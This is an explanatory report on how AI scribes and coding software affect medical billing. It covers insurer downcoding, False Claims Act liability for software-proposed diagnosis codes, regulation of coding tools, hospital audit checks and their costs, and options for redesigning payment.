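No published figures show how many of Cigna's reductions doctors have contested or how many Cigna has reversed. The available figures cover denials, or insurers' refusals to pay, in general. Doctors appeal fewer than 1 percent of denials, and insurers overturn 75 to 80 percent of those appealed, according to Dermatology Times' *The New Economics of Dermatology Claims* (2026). In New York, independent reviewers overturned 46.7 percent of the 51,394 denials that reached them between 2019 and 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*.

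These rates are weak evidence about the denials that nobody appeals. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, doctors appeal ten, and eight of the appeals succeed. At least eight of the 1,000 denials were wrong, and at most 998 were. The true share is probably well below the 80 percent success rate on appeal, since doctors tend to appeal the cases they expect to win.

Surveys have a different weakness, because doctors who have lost money to downcoding are more likely to answer them. LUGPA's *New Joint Survey Shows Escalating Insurer Downcoding Threatening Independent Specialty Practices* (2026) reports a survey by two associations of independent urology and cancer practices, in which 75 percent of respondents said that downcoding had increased over the past year. The Illinois State Medical Society's *New survey finds nearly three quarters of Illinois physicians have experienced downcoding*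 (2026) is based on more than 330 responses. The groups behind both surveys campaign against the practice. However, some doctors may not know that their visits have been downcoded. Hardy notes that some insurers record the reduction as an ordinary contractual adjustment, without a remark code that identifies it. The same visit may then be level 4 in the doctor's database and level 3 in the insurer's.

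Appeals also depend on insurers responding. In a case covering all kinds of payment disputes, the California Department of Managed Health Care found that two Health Net plans had failed to resolve more than 52,000 on time.

### The escalation argument

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky argue that scribes and downcoding could become an arms race. Doctors who adopt scribes bill more for the same visits. Insurers respond with audits, automatic downcoding or lower rates at contract renewal. Doctors then have more reason to adopt software, to recover lost income and defend their codes. A doctor who adopts late may miss the early gains and still be paid the reduced rates.

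In an invented example, ten identical practices each receive $1 million a year from one insurer. A scribe raises a practice's billing by 3 percent, close to the increase per visit at UCSF. Eight practices adopt it in the first year, and the insurer later cuts its rates for all ten to bring its total spending back to where it was.

| Year | What happens | Early adopters' revenue | Late adopters' revenue | Insurer's spending |
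|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight practices adopt scribes | +3.0% | 0 | +2.4% |
| 2 | Insurer cuts rates by 2.3% | +0.6% | −2.3% | 0 |
| 3 | The other two adopt scribes | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| 4 | Insurer cuts rates again | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the four years, an early adopter gains about $42,000 and a late one loses about $18,000, before software costs. From the fourth year, all ten practices code 3 percent higher and pay for scribes, but none earns more. A practice that stopped using its scribe would lose 3 percent.

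The loss to late adopters in this example comes entirely from the across-the-board cut. A policy like Cigna's, which reduces only the claims of doctors who bill more than their peers, should affect practices without scribes less than practices with them. A large hospital system may have enough bargaining power to refuse a lower rate that a small practice has to accept, so the practices that gained least from the software could bear most of the cut. Nobody has measured whether rates have fallen in response to scribes.

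The race will not necessarily leave things worse than they were. If the extra codes are accurate, practices that used to undercode complex patients will receive a fairer share of the insurer's money. But Dai and colleagues see a risk that the race will end in more administration and little improvement in care.

In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, brought together leaders of health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies to discuss the problem. The published conclusions resembled those of Dai and colleagues: AI is raising billing intensity, insurers are starting to respond with downcoding and other payment cuts, and the effect of those cuts is unknown. Participants generally favoured lower prices as the remedy.

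The workshop is better evidence of what insurers and hospitals believe than of what has happened. Participants spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed, and insurers described an immediate rise in coding when providers switched the tools on. But *AI's unintended consequences* (Axios, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, conceded that there was not yet good data for 2025. One of the institute's few figures, a gain of $1,004 per provider per month, comes from a report on customers of the scribe company Suki and is about four times the gain at UCSF.

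The institute also warned that payment cuts could fall on providers that never had the tools, citing federal data suggesting that such providers are more often small, rural and independent. The data cover hospitals' use of predictive AI in 2023 and 2024, so they are only a rough guide to who lacks an AI scribe or coding software.

### What a hospital must know to break the law

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for federal money or causes somebody else to submit one. People act knowingly if they know the claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government does not have to prove that they intended to defraud it. In a 2023 case about the drug prices that the supermarket chain SuperValu had reported, the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it believed at the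 time, not on what a reasonable person could have believed.

An honest mistake is therefore not a violation, whether it began with a person or a program. If software proposed the code, a court would ask what the people who bought, configured and supervised the software knew. Four cases involving D62, the code for acute blood-loss anaemia, show how the answer could vary.

- A coder reads the chart and wrongly accepts the suggestion. This is a mistake, but once the hospital identifies the overpayment it generally has 60 days to return the money. If it knowingly keeps the money for longer, it can become liable.
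- The hospital bills every suggestion without review and never checks a sample. The government could argue that this is reckless disregard.
- Coders tell managers that the software adds D62 to ordinary births, and the managers leave it running. This is close to actual knowledge, and it resembles what the government alleged in the $23 million UCHealth case.
- A vendor tunes its product to propose codes that it knows charts do not support. The vendor could be liable for causing the false claims, even though the hospital sent the bills.

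No court appears to have yet applied this standard to codes proposed by a machine-learning model. The UCHealth case concerned a fixed rule and ended in a settlement.

By law, a defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim, or about $16,000 for a single unjustified D62 worth $581. At that rate, baseless codes would lose money on average if the government caught one in 28. But most cases settle for much less, and on UCHealth's settlement terms the government would have to catch one in two for the codes to lose money.

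The Act covers births that Medicaid pays for but not those that private insurers pay for, so Blue Cross plans have to rely on their contracts and on state law. Even under the Act, it can be hard to prove that a diagnosis was false when doctors disagree about the criteria. In 2019 a federal appeals court held, in a case against the hospice company AseraCare, that a reasonable difference of opinion between doctors is not enough to make a claim false. Other appeals courts have taken a broader view of what counts as false. ICD-10-CM has no haemoglobin threshold for D62, so many doubtful codes would be open to this kind of disagreement.

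Legal action is also slow. UCHealth, for example, settled seven years after its rule began. The government often learns of false billing from employees, and autonomous coding leaves fewer employees who could notice it.

### Rules for the software itself

Very few rules apply directly to coding tools. Congress excluded software for billing and claims from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016, so the Food and Drug Administration does not review it. In its July 2026 briefing, the GAO treated federal oversight of scribes and coding software as an open question and concluded that policymakers need more information about how well the tools perform before they can decide how much oversight is appropriate.

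States have mostly regulated insurers' software. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists, for example, an Alabama law that prohibits coverage decisions made solely by AI. None of the listed laws sets an equivalent rule for hospital software that proposes diagnoses.

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. Its list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for health services and systems that set prices for health insurance. The list does not mention coding hospital bills, so coding tools would normally fall outside it. Rules on medical devices may be more likely to apply to AI scribes than to coding software, because a scribe's summary of a consultation can influence treatment. In England, the National Health Service treats scribes that summarise with generative AI as likely medical devices.

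### Checks that hospitals can run

Hospitals have better material for checking codes than insurers or courts do, because they hold the notes, the laboratory results and sometimes the recordings. The costs in the table are rough estimates, based on a coder who costs $60 an hour and takes 22 minutes to code a record, a physician who costs $160 an hour and takes 15 minutes to judge a diagnosis, and a reviewer who needs half an hour to compare a 20-minute recording with its note.

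| Check | What the hospital compares | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-coding | Billed codes with those of a coder who can't see them | Errors in the note | $22 per record |
| Clinical validity review | A diagnosis with test results and treatment | Illness that nobody tested for | $40 per record |
| Trend monitoring | How often a code and its usual treatment occur | Long-standing errors | Almost nothing per record |
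| Two-way search | Billed codes with the software's lists of missed and unsupported ones | Errors the software can't recognise | Software, plus review of each list |
| Log of proposals | Codes proposed with codes billed | Whether either is right | Storage |
| Audio review | The recording with the signed note | What the doctor saw or thought but did not say | $30 per visit |

**Blind re-coding.** A plain random sample is inefficient for uncommon codes. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 births a year and bills D62 for 300 of them. A random sample of 300 births would include about 30 with the code, and if reviewers rejected six of those, the true error rate could be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent. Reviewing 150 births with the code and 150 without it takes about the same work, and narrows the range for a 20 percent error rate to about 14 to 27 percent. Reviewers can also use the births without the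 code to estimate how often coders miss anaemia, though less precisely. If they found no missed cases in those 150 births, up to 2 percent of all births without the code, or 54 women, could still have it.

Researchers have used re-coding to measure errors since at least the 1980s. No published study appears to have tested whether a hospital that routinely re-codes a sample submits fewer wrong bills afterwards. The Wisconsin pilot comes closest. Its coders checked whether notes supported codes already entered, so they were not blind, but they found a template fault that the hospital's automatic monitoring had missed.

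One Blue Cross plan used clinical validity review on D62 and rejected more than 80 percent of the cases at one hospital system. A hospital can do the same review for $40 a chart, far less than the $581 at stake. It should set the criteria in advance and include some women without the code, as an outside study did.

ICD10monitor advises hospitals to compare their case-mix index and visit levels before and after they adopt AI. These broad measures change for many reasons, so the ratio of treatments to codes for one condition is more useful. In the Blue Cross data, hospitals where D62 grew fastest had 20 transfusions for every 100 D62 codes in 2022 and about 10 in early 2025, while the figure at other hospitals stayed between 13 and 14. A hospital in the first group that tracked its own ratio would have seen it halve and could have pulled charts to find out why. The ratio alone would not show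 whether the added codes were false or described milder cases. But a hospital, unlike an insurer, can easily list the women with D62 whose haemoglobin hardly fell.

A hospital can use the same software to find both codes that the chart supports but the bill lacks and codes on the bill that the chart doesn't support. Suppose the software finds 30 missed D62 codes and 25 unsupported ones. The hospital gains $17,430 if it acts only on the first list and $2,905 if it acts on both. Acting on both therefore means giving up $14,525 for an accurate record, though it also reduces the hospital's legal risk. The hospital may worry that a prosecutor could use its knowledge of the unsupported codes, but if it buys only the first list to avoid that knowledge, it could be accused of deliberate ignorance. There appears to be no published trial of this approach.

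**A log of what the software proposed.** ICD10monitor recommends an audit trail that shows who accepted or overrode each suggestion. Reviewers need the log to compare accepted suggestions with codes that people chose unaided, and developers need it to separate the software's codes from people's codes in training data. A hospital could also test its coders by inserting known false suggestions into a copy of old charts and using the log to count how many they accept. The Peterson institute has suggested that providers should tell insurers when AI helped to produce a code, which would let insurers see whether bills rise when the software is used. Insurers could also use the disclosure to downcode those claims automatically, so hospitals have a reason to resist it.

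**Audio against note.** Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the recording with the note, but no published study has tested them as a routine check. Only these audits, among the checks here, would catch a scribe that wrote down a diagnosis nobody had mentioned. They would also produce false alarms, because a doctor may read a blood result on the screen and add the diagnosis without saying it aloud. They require the hospital to keep sensitive recordings, which some tools discard and others keep for only 30 days.

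The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (AHA, 2026) says hospitals have robust auditing and compliance programmes but gives no figures on what those audits find. Publishing the results, including the shares of errors that were overcoding and undercoding, would help hospitals answer insurers' accusations.

### Changing what the codes are worth

Payers could also reduce the reward for a doubtful code, so that fewer people have a reason to add it.

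The simplest change is to have fewer severity tiers. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 births, 100 of them with D62, a payer could merge the two groups and pay $4,964 for every birth. Adding the code would then earn nothing. But a hospital that takes referrals, with 300 anaemic women in every 1,000, would receive $116 less per birth than its care costs, and would have a reason to send such women elsewhere. Coders would also have less reason to record D62, so the data would understate anaemia instead of overstating it. In 2018 CMS decided on a similar change for doctors, with one rate for office visits at levels 2 to 4 from 2021. It withdrew the plan a year later, after doctors with many complex patients objected that they would lose money.

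A payer could instead count D62 only if the claim includes a transfusion or an iron infusion. This would exclude mild anaemia that needed no treatment, which insurers object to paying for. But either treatment would pay for itself if it cost the hospital less than $581, which could encourage unnecessary transfusions, and these are more harmful than unnecessary codes. A doctor who rightly chose to monitor a patient would earn the hospital less than one who treated her too readily. Jürges and Köberlein had the same worry about the German payment for the 121st hour of ventilation.

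Payment could also depend on a measurement, such as a minimum fall in haemoglobin. A laboratory result is harder to falsify than a newborn's weight, because a machine produces it. But staff decide when to take the blood, and haemoglobin reads lower after a woman receives a lot of intravenous fluid, so results would probably cluster just past the threshold, as birth weights did in Germany.

Payers could set the level of an office visit by time alone. A scribe's wording would then no longer affect the level, and an auditor can compare the total time a doctor bills in a day with her schedule. But time-based payment rewards slow visits and penalises a doctor whose scribe saves her two minutes per patient. An established patient's visit now qualifies for level 4 by time at 30 minutes, so a 28-minute visit would tend to become a 30-minute one. The time counted also includes work on the record after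 the patient has left, which nobody observes.

Automatic offsets cut the price when average coded severity rises, without changing the codes. They control total spending without anyone reviewing individual charts. Medicare made such corrections after its 2008 reform and reduces payments to private plans each year. The drawback is that these offsets cut payments to careful coders as much as to aggressive ones. They also require the payer to estimate how much of the rise is due to coding. If the payer attributes all of it to coding when patients are sicker, it will underpay for their care.

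The Peterson institute has proposed a narrower offset, which would lower the price of level 4 and 5 visits only for practices whose coding rises suddenly. This would penalise a clinic that corrected its undercoding and moved from 40 to 50 percent high-level visits, while a clinic that had billed 65 percent for years would lose nothing. The institute also suggests that payers eventually revalue visits and hospital stays to reflect the work that AI saves. Practices without the software would then receive less for work that takes them as long as before.
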